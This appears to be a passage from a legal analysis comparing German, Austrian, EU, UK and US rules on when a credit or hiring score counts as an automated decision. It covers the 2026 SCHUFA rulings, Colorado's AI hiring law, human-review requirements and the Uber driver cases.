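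The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, settled much of this on 21 October 2026 in four parallel cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that in 2023 four people asked SCHUFA how it had rated them, who had received the ratings and exactly how it had calculated them. SCHUFA sent tables of scores, rating grades and probabilities and referred them to the internet for the rest. In 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden found this inadequate and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including the weight of the main criteria.

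The BGH set aside those orders and sent the cases back. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that the Dresden court was wrong to order an explanation without finding that a score had largely determined any company's decision about a contract. A person has a right to a detailed explanation only if that happened and they suffered a significant disadvantage as a result. Under these rulings, someone who is merely curious about their score and hasn't been turned away by a company cannot demand the weights, but can still get the ordinary free copy of the data SCHUFA holds.

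Under the BGH's rulings, applicants must in principle state and prove that the score was decisive, but the court eases this burden. dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) quotes the court as calling the relief "considerable". Applicants need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an adverse decision close to that time, such as refusing a loan. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. The BGH expressly departed from several higher regional courts on this point.

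An applicant can usually prove both facts with documents. The free copy of SCHUFA's data shows which scores went to which companies and when, and a refusal letter or saved email shows when the contract fell through. The copies in these four cases covered only the previous twelve months, so an applicant who waits too long may no longer find the entry.

SCHUFA may try to cast doubt on the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026). Under German procedure, it generally does not have to prove the opposite, and solid evidence of another explanation can be enough. For example, a bank's file might show that the applicant earned too little for the loan, whatever the score. PayTechLaw had already advised lenders to record how much weight they give the score relative to other criteria. Those records could now determine the outcome of a dispute between the applicant and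 the agency, even though the lender is not a party to it.

In the harder case, which Munich described, SCHUFA sends a low score together with the record of an unpaid debt, and the bank refuses the next day. If the debt alone is enough to undermine the presumption, the rule mainly helps people with clean records, and everyone else must again prove how the bank reached its decision. If it isn't enough, SCHUFA will sometimes have to explain a score that made no difference. The press reports of the rulings do not resolve this or mention a fixed number of days between score and refusal.

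The four claimants have not yet won anything. The Dresden court must now establish whether each of them lost a contract around the time of a SCHUFA report, and the claimants must make their vaguely worded claims more precise. If they succeed, SCHUFA's answers from 2023 were insufficient, and the court will have to decide how much more information SCHUFA must give them. Reuters reported that SCHUFA nevertheless welcomed the rulings as confirming its practice on central points.

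### Austria's insistence on a concrete decision

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had reached a similar position on 11 June 2026 in case Ra 2026/04/0002. A man had asked a credit agency in 2021 for information about his data. The only relevant event on record was a mail-order company's enquiry about his score in April 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, but it did not find out whether the company had refused him.

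The lower court thought it was enough that the score might have influenced a decision, because the score was an important factor in how the company dealt with customers generally. The agency objected that it was being made to explain a decision it might have favoured "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency and set the judgment aside. A general finding about how the company uses scores was not enough. The court said that without findings on a particular decision about this man, nobody could assess whether the score had largely influenced that decision or whether the result had seriously affected him.

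This rejects what Leipzig had accepted and matches the first half of the BGH's rulings. But the BGH also accepts timing in place of proof that the score drove a refusal. The Austrian judgment contains no such presumption and did not need one, since there was no refusal to explain. An Austrian court considering a refusal could still infer the score's influence from the circumstances.

The case also shows that the requirement is hard to meet when the score is old. Seven years had passed since the enquiry, and a mail-order company may well have kept no record of which payment methods it offered one customer in 2019.

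### An energy contract that lasted a minute

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, had far better facts to work with when it decided a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 on 25 September 2025. On 17 October 2023 a broker applied on a customer's behalf to Unsere Wasserkraft, a supplier of electricity and gas. Within a minute the customer received an email welcoming him and another refusing him because of his creditworthiness. Between the two emails, the supplier had fetched his "RiskIndicator" from KSV1870. He said the value was 403, on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk.

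KSV1870 denied that it had decided anything, saying it had supplied a "simple recommendation" and had no influence over the supplier's criteria. The supplier said the refusal had no significant effect because the customer found another contract.

The authority concluded from the timing that no person had taken part, because nobody could check an application, query a database, decide and write a message in one minute. The supplier had also admitted that the process was automated, and its later letter suggested that its system refused everyone with a score of 400 or more. The authority concluded that the score was a decisive criterion and perhaps the only one.

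The letter is stronger evidence than the speed of the refusal. The speed shows that a machine refused the applicant, but a machine can also weigh income, account age and many other factors in a second. The cut-off of 400 and his score of 403 show that the score made the difference. KSV1870 later checked the score by hand and lowered it. noyb's *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* maintains that a contract would then have been possible without any problem. The supplier offered him one in January 2024, on worse terms, but he had already signed with a competitor at a higher price.

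The authority held that both companies had made automated decisions within Article 22, but that only KSV1870 had broken the prohibition. The supplier could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and checking even 6,000 by hand at half an hour each would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time staff. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer and never meant to have one, and the authority found no Austrian statute that allowed the scoring. The authority barred KSV1870 from calculating scores about the customer for automated decisions unless he consents. It also ordered both companies to explain the logic to him within four weeks, though either could suspend that order by appealing.

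It is strange that the company that chose the cut-off and refused the customer was excused, while the one that supplied the score was not. The text of Article 22 does lead to this result, but the authority's comparison was too favourable to the supplier because it considered only full automation and a manual check of every application. A person could have checked only refusals, or only applicants within a few points of the cut-off, and caught this case at a fraction of the cost.

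KSV1870 also argued that the refusal came seven weeks before the SCHUFA judgment. This argument failed because the Court of Justice's interpretations of EU law normally apply to earlier events as well. The ban protects only this complainant, though noyb (2025) considered it a win against the agency's fully automated rating.

### One refusal under each approach

Suppose the loan applicant with the newly settled debt has a score of 580. SCHUFA sends the bank the score and the record of the debt on a Monday. On Thursday the bank refuses the loan without giving reasons. To get an explanation from SCHUFA, the applicant has to show that the score counts as a decision under Article 22. The table does not cover Germany's new section 37a.

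| Approach | What the applicant has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| LG Leipzig | That SCHUFA calculated the score and passed it on | Wins, and would win without the refusal |
| LG Bamberg | That lenders pay for scores and treat them as important | Wins |
| LG Bayreuth | That this bank refused this loan after receiving a poor score | Wins unless SCHUFA brings evidence of other reasons |
| OLG München and OLG Nürnberg | That the refusal depended on the score and not on the debt or the applicant's income | Loses without evidence from inside the bank |
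| BGH | That the score went out on Monday and the refusal followed on Thursday | Wins unless SCHUFA shakes the presumption |
| Verwaltungsgerichtshof | That the bank refused this loan and the score largely determined the refusal | Has a concrete decision, but no presumption to connect it to the score |
| Datenschutzbehörde | That the score largely determined the refusal | Depends on what the authority learns from the bank |

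Small changes in the facts can affect the applicant's claim. If the bank grants the loan, the applicant has no claim to a detailed explanation under the BGH's rulings. If SCHUFA sends only the record of the debt, there is no score to explain. If the bank refuses after one minute, the applicant can also argue that the bank itself made an automated decision, which is harder to show when the refusal comes after three days.

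In a complaint to a data protection authority, the last row of the table, the authority can question both companies, whereas in a civil case the applicant has to find the evidence. The Austrian customer learned how the supplier's process worked from the supplier's statement to the authority. For someone who has only a refusal, a complaint may be a better start than a lawsuit.

Proving that the score was decisive is not always enough, because the effect must also be significant. OLG Nürnberg asked whether the contract concerned something important to daily life and whether it was unavailable to the applicant elsewhere, even on much worse terms. The energy customer would have failed that test because he found another, more expensive supplier. But the Datenschutzbehörde treated the higher price and the effort of finding a new contract as a significant effect.

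### Whether a presumption is fair to the scorer

Scoring agencies can reasonably object to a presumption that their scores were decisive, because they do not see how their customers make decisions and would need evidence held by those customers to rebut it. OLG Nürnberg added that the agency's contracts forbid customers to rely on the score alone, and that the agency may trust this promise until it learns of a reason to doubt it. The court considered it disproportionate to make the agency responsible in advance for its customers' breaches. The lender remains bound by Article 22 in any case.

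LG Bayreuth replies that the agency can ask its customers. It could also require them by contract to keep a short record of why they refuse people. This answer works well for future cases, but less well for refusals from years ago. The existing contract clause is a weaker defence, since a bank can comply with it and still follow the score closely.

The more serious problem is that a presumption based on timing will sometimes be wrong, since the debt that lowered a score may have been enough on its own to make the bank refuse. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. In a dispute about information, if a court wrongly presumes that the score influenced the bank, the agency has the modest burden of explaining a score that mattered less than the court believed. The opposite mistake means the applicant never learns why the score was low.

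The balance is different for compensation, because a mistaken presumption could make an agency pay for breaking a prohibition on account of something a bank did without the agency's knowledge. The BGH's four cases were about explanations, so a court that uses the same presumption to award money, as the court in Bayreuth did, should justify that separately.

### Whether a refusal must come first

noyb's complaint against KSV1870 is a good argument against waiting for harm. The agency lowered the customer's score once he challenged it, but by then he had lost the contract and signed a worse one. If he could have examined the score beforehand, he might have had it changed in time. noyb also argues that a rating so easily changed on request may not be very accurate, and such inaccuracy would affect people whom no company has refused yet. Some people with low scores will never get the refusal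 they need, because they expect to be refused and don't apply for loans.

The courts can answer that the GDPR gives the right to learn the logic behind an automated decision only to people whom that decision has significantly affected. OLG Nürnberg also thought that a list of the data an agency holds and uses is enough to find mistakes. Such a list can reveal a wrong address or somebody else's debt, but it is little help to a person whose data are all correct and who wants to know which item is lowering their score. KSV1870 had told its customer that each factor could have a positive, negative or neutral effect, which, as the Datenschutzbehörde pointed out, covers every conceivable effect.

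In Germany, the legislature has largely sided with applicants. Reuters reports that the right to an explanation under section 37a does not depend on a failed contract. Berliner Zeitung notes that the new law's effect on older scores and pending requests is unclear, so the BGH's presumption will matter for some time. In Austria, an applicant must still identify a decision before asking how an agency arrived at the score.

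## How much reliance triggers legal duties under different laws

German and Austrian courts have argued for years over how closely a lender must follow a score before the score itself counts as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 imposes duties when a report on a person plays any part in a refusal. Recent British and Californian rules apply only if no person took a meaningful part in the decision.

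To compare the laws, suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. A vendor's software scores and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter, who can see the scores, reads only the top 100 before choosing whom to interview. Nobody considers the other 400 before they are rejected. A law firm's note, Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), calls a process much like this relatively common.

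### Tests that need little or no reliance

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when someone takes an adverse action, such as refusing a loan or a job, "based in whole or in part on any information contained in a consumer report". Even if the report was the least important reason for refusing a loan, the lender must notify the applicant, name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and explain how to get a free copy of the file and dispute errors. An employer must give the applicant a copy of the report before turning them down.

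These duties fall on the relying party. The agency has its own duties, such as following reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate, regardless of how its customers use the reports. American courts therefore never have to decide, as the Court of Justice did for SCHUFA, whether customers' habitual use of its reports makes the agency a decision-maker.

The Act is also narrow because a consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, broadly a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Credit agencies plainly qualify, but it is debatable whether a vendor of CV-ranking software does. An employer that builds its own ranking model and runs it on the CVs it receives is outside the rule, even if it always follows the model's ranking.

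Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including credit scoring and software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can avoid that label if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The article gives four situations where this can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work. Software that removes duplicate applications would easily qualify.

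But the exception in Article 6(3) never covers a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Scoring a named applicant's likely performance is profiling, so the vendor of the ranking software cannot use the exception, even if it could show that recruiters ignore the ranking. A listed system that scores people is therefore high-risk whether or not anyone relies on the scores, because its classification depends on the purpose for which the vendor supplies it.

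Most of the resulting duties fall on the vendor, which must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer has lighter duties, such as assigning competent overseers and telling applicants about the system. None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The postponement was part of an AI package that the EU adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

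### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's legislature has tried two phrases. The first, in its AI Act of 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The definition was easy to meet because the output only had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering it. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

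Colorado replaced its original AI Act before anyone had to comply with it. The state first moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Act Implementation Delayed*, 2025). The governor then signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (National Law Review, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, 2026). Older guides that present "substantial factor" as Colorado's test are out of date.

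The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to technology that "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the old one. For example, if a recruiter would have rejected an applicant anyway, it was enough under the 2024 law that the score could have changed the result, but the new law requires that the score did affect it.

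The Colorado Department of Law was left to decide how much more than trivial the factor must be. In August 2026, its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions of "de minimis". The first covered a factor only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The second covered any factor that was "not a substantial factor", which could be true when independent information played a significantly larger role. If the recruiter gives the score a fifth of the weight and the CV and interview the rest, the score would count as more than de minimis under the first definition but might well not under the second.

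The Department chose the second definition for its October draft. "Substantial factor" returned to Colorado law a few months after the legislature removed it, this time in something like its ordinary sense. A critic could object that the definition stretches the statute, because few people would call a factor with a fifth of the weight de minimis.

The Department also added a presumption that the score influenced the decision. In both drafts, it applied if the decision was consistent with the score and either the decision-maker had seen the score or the employer had used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The rules the Department adopted on 19 November appear to go further. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes them as presuming influence when the employer reviewed the score "before or during the decision-making process".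 The employer can now use a decision that contradicts the score as evidence to rebut the presumption.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

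An employer covered by the act must tell applicants that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the technology's role. It must also offer a way to correct data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. A vendor must supply documentation, including known limitations, only if it marketed, configured or sold the tool for such decisions. This trigger suits a scorer better than the one in the SCHUFA judgment, because a vendor at least knows what it advertised.

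The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rules become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the act, and the state's attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

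### A score that outweighs everything else

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The city's consumer agency narrowed that phrase by rule to cases where an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

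This test is more exact than the "draws strongly" test in the SCHUFA judgment, and probably somewhat stricter, since a bank could draw strongly on a score that ranked second among its reasons. The employer or employment agency must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

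Unlike the other two cases, using a score to overrule someone counts regardless of how much weight the score usually carries. If a recruiter wants to interview an applicant but company policy forbids it because the score is too low, the law applies to the employer even if scores rarely matter.

### Decisions in which no person took a real part

California's privacy regulations and the British rules require the most reliance before legal duties apply. The California regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Substantial replacement means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

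An earlier draft of these regulations would also have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. California's privacy agency dropped that wording in 2025, so the rules don't cover an employer whose recruiter reads the CV but gives the score most of the weight. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, urged Colorado to narrow its test, citing California's for comparison.

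The duties apply to businesses that use the technology and are large enough or handle enough personal data. They must give notice before using it, explain afterwards how it worked in the person's case, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Employers need not offer either if they use the tool only to assess ability to do the job and it works without unlawful discrimination. Compliance begins on 1 January 2027, the same day as in Colorado. Since October 2025, California's separate rules on employment discrimination have covered any system that merely "facilitates" a hiring decision, so the same ranking software can be covered by one set of the state's rules but not the other.

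In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. This suggests that having a person sign off on a score may not count as meaningful involvement, but Parliament did not specify how much more is required.

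The UK provisions have applied since 5 February 2026, and the duties fall on the organisation that makes the decision. That organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions that the EU version still requires, unless it uses sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it. The words "in the taking of the decision" focus on what the employer does with the score rather than how the vendor calculated it.

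### A limit on reliance in criminal sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a score but limited how much weight they may give it. The laws above, by contrast, allow heavy reliance but attach certain duties to it, or restrict it, with exceptions.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting that he denied joining. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, partly because the vendor kept its method secret, so he could not test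 them.

The court rejected his appeal but said judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can safely live under supervision, as long as it is not "determinative". Judges must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings, for instance that the vendor does not disclose how the tool weighs the factors behind a score and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as too risky.

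Loomis lost because the trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Whether the score changed the sentence is the right question, but the only evidence was the judge's own word. People are bad at telling what influenced them, and a judge whose sentence is under appeal has a reason to say that the score changed nothing. Requiring independent reasons for the sentence helps only a little, since a judge who has already seen "high risk" can usually find other facts in a criminal record that point the same way. The decision still binds trial courts in Wisconsin. EU financial law similarly limits reliance by forbidding institutions to rely mechanistically on credit ratings.

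### The same hiring process under every test

The table applies each test to the 500 applicants. It assumes each law covers the employer and the applicants. *Loomis* concerns sentencing, so its row is only an analogy.

| Test | The 400 nobody reads | The 100 the recruiter reads | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, profiling rule in Article 6(3) | Covered | Covered | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
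| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, "in whole or in part" | Covered if the vendor is a consumer reporting agency | The same, if the score played any part in a rejection | In force |
| Colorado 2024, "substantial factor" | Would have been covered | Would have been covered | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado 2026, "materially influence" | Covered | Presumed covered, but evidence of an independent review can rebut this | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted |
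| EU GDPR, "draws strongly" | Covered | Depends on how closely the recruiter follows the score | In force |
| New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | Covered, since the score is the only factor | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter | In force |
| California, "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter properly analyses the score and the CV | Compliance starts on 1 January 2027 |
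| UK, "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Probably not covered | In force |
| *Loomis*, "determinative" | Not allowed, since the score settles the outcome | Allowed if other reasons support the result | Binding in Wisconsin sentencing |

The law covers the 400 unread applicants almost everywhere, because only their scores affected the result. The laws disagree mainly about the 100 whose applications somebody read. Having a conscientious recruiter at the end of the process does not exempt the employer from any of these laws, since the recruiter never saw most of the applicants whom the score eliminated.

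The employer might reply that it never decided anything about the 400 and stopped reading once it had enough good candidates. That argument has some force if the employer leaves their applications open and later returns to them, but very little if it fills the job from the top 100 and closes the vacancy.

### How employers can step around the wording

The easiest way to respond to a legal test of human involvement is to add a human reviewer. Suppose the employer assigns someone to the 400 low-ranked applications who spends ten seconds on each, about 67 minutes in total, and confirms every rejection. This review fails the Californian definition, because nobody can analyse a CV and a score in ten seconds, and it would hardly be meaningful involvement under the British one. But the applicants see only a rejection, and the employer can truthfully tell them that a person looked at their application.

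Colorado's law is harder to evade in this way. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the act has no general exception for human review, so the employer is covered whenever the score remains a real factor. Because of the presumption, the employer must also produce the evidence. Staney reports that this evidence includes whether the reviewer had "the time reasonably necessary", so a log showing 400 reviews in 67 minutes would weaken the employer's case.

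An employer may be able to avoid a legal test based on a score's weight by splitting the score. Suppose a New York employer gives a vendor's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and experience 20%. The employer needs a bias audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the vendor then splits its product into a "skills" score and a "fit" score, each worth 25%, the interview becomes the heaviest single criterion. The employer can argue that the law no longer applies, even though the software still contributes half of the total. A court might treat the two scores as one, but the rule's wording does not clearly require it to.

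Employers in New York may be using the leeway in the definition to avoid the law's duties, but outsiders cannot tell. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices. Some of the remaining employers may have been breaking the law, but others may have used no such tool or concluded that their recruiters had enough discretion. Because each employer decides for itself whether the definition covers it, a missing audit does not prove a violation.

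Employers can also hide the score from the recruiter. If the software supplies only an alphabetical list of the best 100 applicants, the recruiter can honestly claim to have judged every CV on its merits. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Colorado's adopted rules address this by also covering output that an employer uses to filter or narrow what the decision-maker considers. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example in the October draft that treated a ranking from "strongest" to "weakest" in the same way as a numerical score. Under the same draft, an employer that hired from a staffing company's AI-generated shortlist remained responsible for it.

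### What a low threshold costs

Businesses objected strongly to the Colorado presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft confused correlation with causation. If a trained recruiter independently reached the same conclusion as the software, the draft presumed that the software had influenced the recruiter. Better tools and better recruiters would agree more often, so the presumption would be wrong more often. Speakers at the public hearing on 26 October also disagreed about this situation, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

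Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence. If the software and a recruiter each reject 80% of applicants for unrelated reasons, they will agree on 68% of them (both reject 64% and both accept 4%). The Department seems to have accepted this argument but not the remedy. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, agreement no longer matters, and seeing the score is enough to trigger the duties. That is easier to prove and less arbitrary, but it covers more decisions than the draft did.

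Crenshaw also argued that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review the output, because it applies to careful and careless employers alike. In California, an employer that properly reviews the output falls outside the rules. But a Colorado employer can get much the same benefit if it also keeps records of the review. Without those records, nobody could distinguish a careful employer from one whose reviewer spends ten seconds on each application.

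The Chamber's request to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs is less reasonable. The exclusion makes sense when a person set the cut-off in advance and it applies to a plain fact, such as a minimum number of years' experience. But if the cut-off applies to a score that software computed, the exclusion would exempt employers from the law in the cases where they rely on the software most.

A low threshold has other drawbacks. Colorado's act has no exemption for small organisations, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so a ten-person charity that screens applicants with an AI tool has to meet the same deadlines as a large company. Applicants may stop reading notices that come with almost every rejection. Crenshaw complained that the Department had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost, which makes it difficult to weigh these burdens against the benefits. The legislature gave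 the Department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would need 0.4 of an additional employee. With so little staff for enforcement, many employers may never have to produce their evidence.

Whether a threshold is too low depends on what it triggers. "In whole or in part" works in American credit law because the main consequence is a letter, and an unnecessary letter does little harm. The same words in Article 22 of the GDPR would forbid most credit scoring unless an exception applied, since nearly every score plays some part in nearly every refusal. A sensible approach would require notice and an explanation at a low level of reliance, and reserve prohibitions and compulsory human reconsideration for scores that largely settle the outcome. Colorado partly does this by requiring reconsideration only where it is commercially reasonable.

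### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal kept the reliance test but changed the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, so that a decision could be necessary even if a human could have taken it instead. It also reworded the article as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, rather than as a right.

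The energy supplier in the Austrian case had to justify automation by the number of applications it received. Under the Commission's wording, even a supplier with ten applications a month would not have had to explain why a person could not read them.

In Vorniceanu's *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, objects that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. The Commission's best reply is that the current test is vague and that a company offering instant loans at night cannot realistically employ someone to approve each one. That reply is fair for instant loans but weaker for decisions with lasting effects, such as refusing someone a job, where a day's delay would do the company little harm.

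Drafts in the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate, dropped the proposed change to Article 22 during 2026. The Council settled its position on the data-protection part of the package on 21 October. Neither the Society for Computers & Law's summary nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists a change to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments.

The proposal could still return, because the Council has to agree a final text with the European Parliament in talks that also include the Commission. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that Parliament had yet to adopt a position. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies in the wording that the Court of Justice interpreted in the SCHUFA case.

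## Human review and how strongly people follow scores

A company that wants to keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR usually points to an employee who looked at the score before acting on it. This works only if the employee meaningfully reviewed the decision, which requires the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. A loan officer who has to confirm 300 refusals a day does not have enough time to do this, even if they have the authority.

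People can review a score before or after the decision, and the law treats the two differently. If a loan officer studies the application before the bank decides, the decision may not be solely automated. If software refuses the applicant and someone reviews the refusal after a complaint, the refusal was still automated, and the review is a safeguard. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, calls review before the decision "human involvement" and review afterwards "human intervention", and warns organisations not to confuse them. Offering appeals therefore doesn't exempt a bank from the rules on automated decisions.

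### The test in European law

Europe's data protection authorities set out the usual test for human oversight in guidelines they adopted in October 2017. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from the Spanish authority (AEPD), repeats the main requirements. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles with no actual influence on the result, the decision still falls under Article 22.

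In his guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, German lawyer Thomas Helbing writes that a human reviewer must have some freedom to decide and must use it. Random spot checks don't meet these conditions, and neither does rejecting only obviously implausible results, because the automated result stands in every other case. Under the Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance, reviewers should also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*.

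A job description can show that a loan officer is free to depart from the score. It is much harder to show that the officer used that freedom, because an officer who thinks hard about each application and agrees with the score every time leaves much the same file as one who follows the score without thinking.

### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this problem on 4 April 2023, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that two risk team employees then investigated under protocols that required them to consider other facts too. The district court had accepted this and, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, treated the two employees' unanimous decision as meaningful human intervention.

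The appeal judges rejected the same account for three of the drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a note from another law firm, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the cases, quotes the court's view that the employees' role was not shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had also not made clear what qualifications these employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of the risk team speaking to drivers before permanently closing their accounts, and no figures on how often it did so.

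The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Looking for an interview is sensible, since a driver may give the reviewer information that the software lacks. But an interview is indirect evidence, because Uber's staff could have interviewed a driver and followed the fraud flag regardless, or studied another driver's trips carefully and never called. The number of reviewers is even weaker evidence, because two people who see the same flag and data can make the same mistake.

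The court ruled the same day on requests from drivers for Ola, a rival company. According to WageIndicator's summary, the drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes at the two companies that the court treated as automated decisions. They include assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, which happen far too often for anyone to review each one.

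All of these cases were requests for information. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, criticises the court for limiting the right to learn an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions, since an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Under this limit, someone who receives a little more human attention may learn less about the score. The fourth driver, for example, could not show that Uber was wrong to refuse an explanation of its software, because Uber had held an interview.

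In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically blocking drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French authority, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Australia's workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider because staff had focused on a customer rating below 85% and had not considered the rider's own view. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary". It was applying a law against unfair deactivation, so it could criticise the decision without first asking whether a machine had made it.

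### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to score job seekers with a system called AMAS. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) describes how it was meant to work. AMAS used ten kinds of data, such as age group, sex, education, health impairments and care duties, to estimate how likely a person was to be employed for a given number of days within a set period. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. According to the news site PPC Land, the group affected which support the person could get. From January 2021, advisers would have had to use the result as a starting point for a conversation and record any disagreement by the job seeker.

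The Datenschutzbehörde, the data protection authority, banned the system in August 2020 unless the AMS could find a proper legal basis for it. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers. But it argued that nobody outside the AMS could enforce those guidelines, and that advisers with shortened appointments might adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It considered the guidelines decisive and treated whether advisers obeyed them as a separate question.

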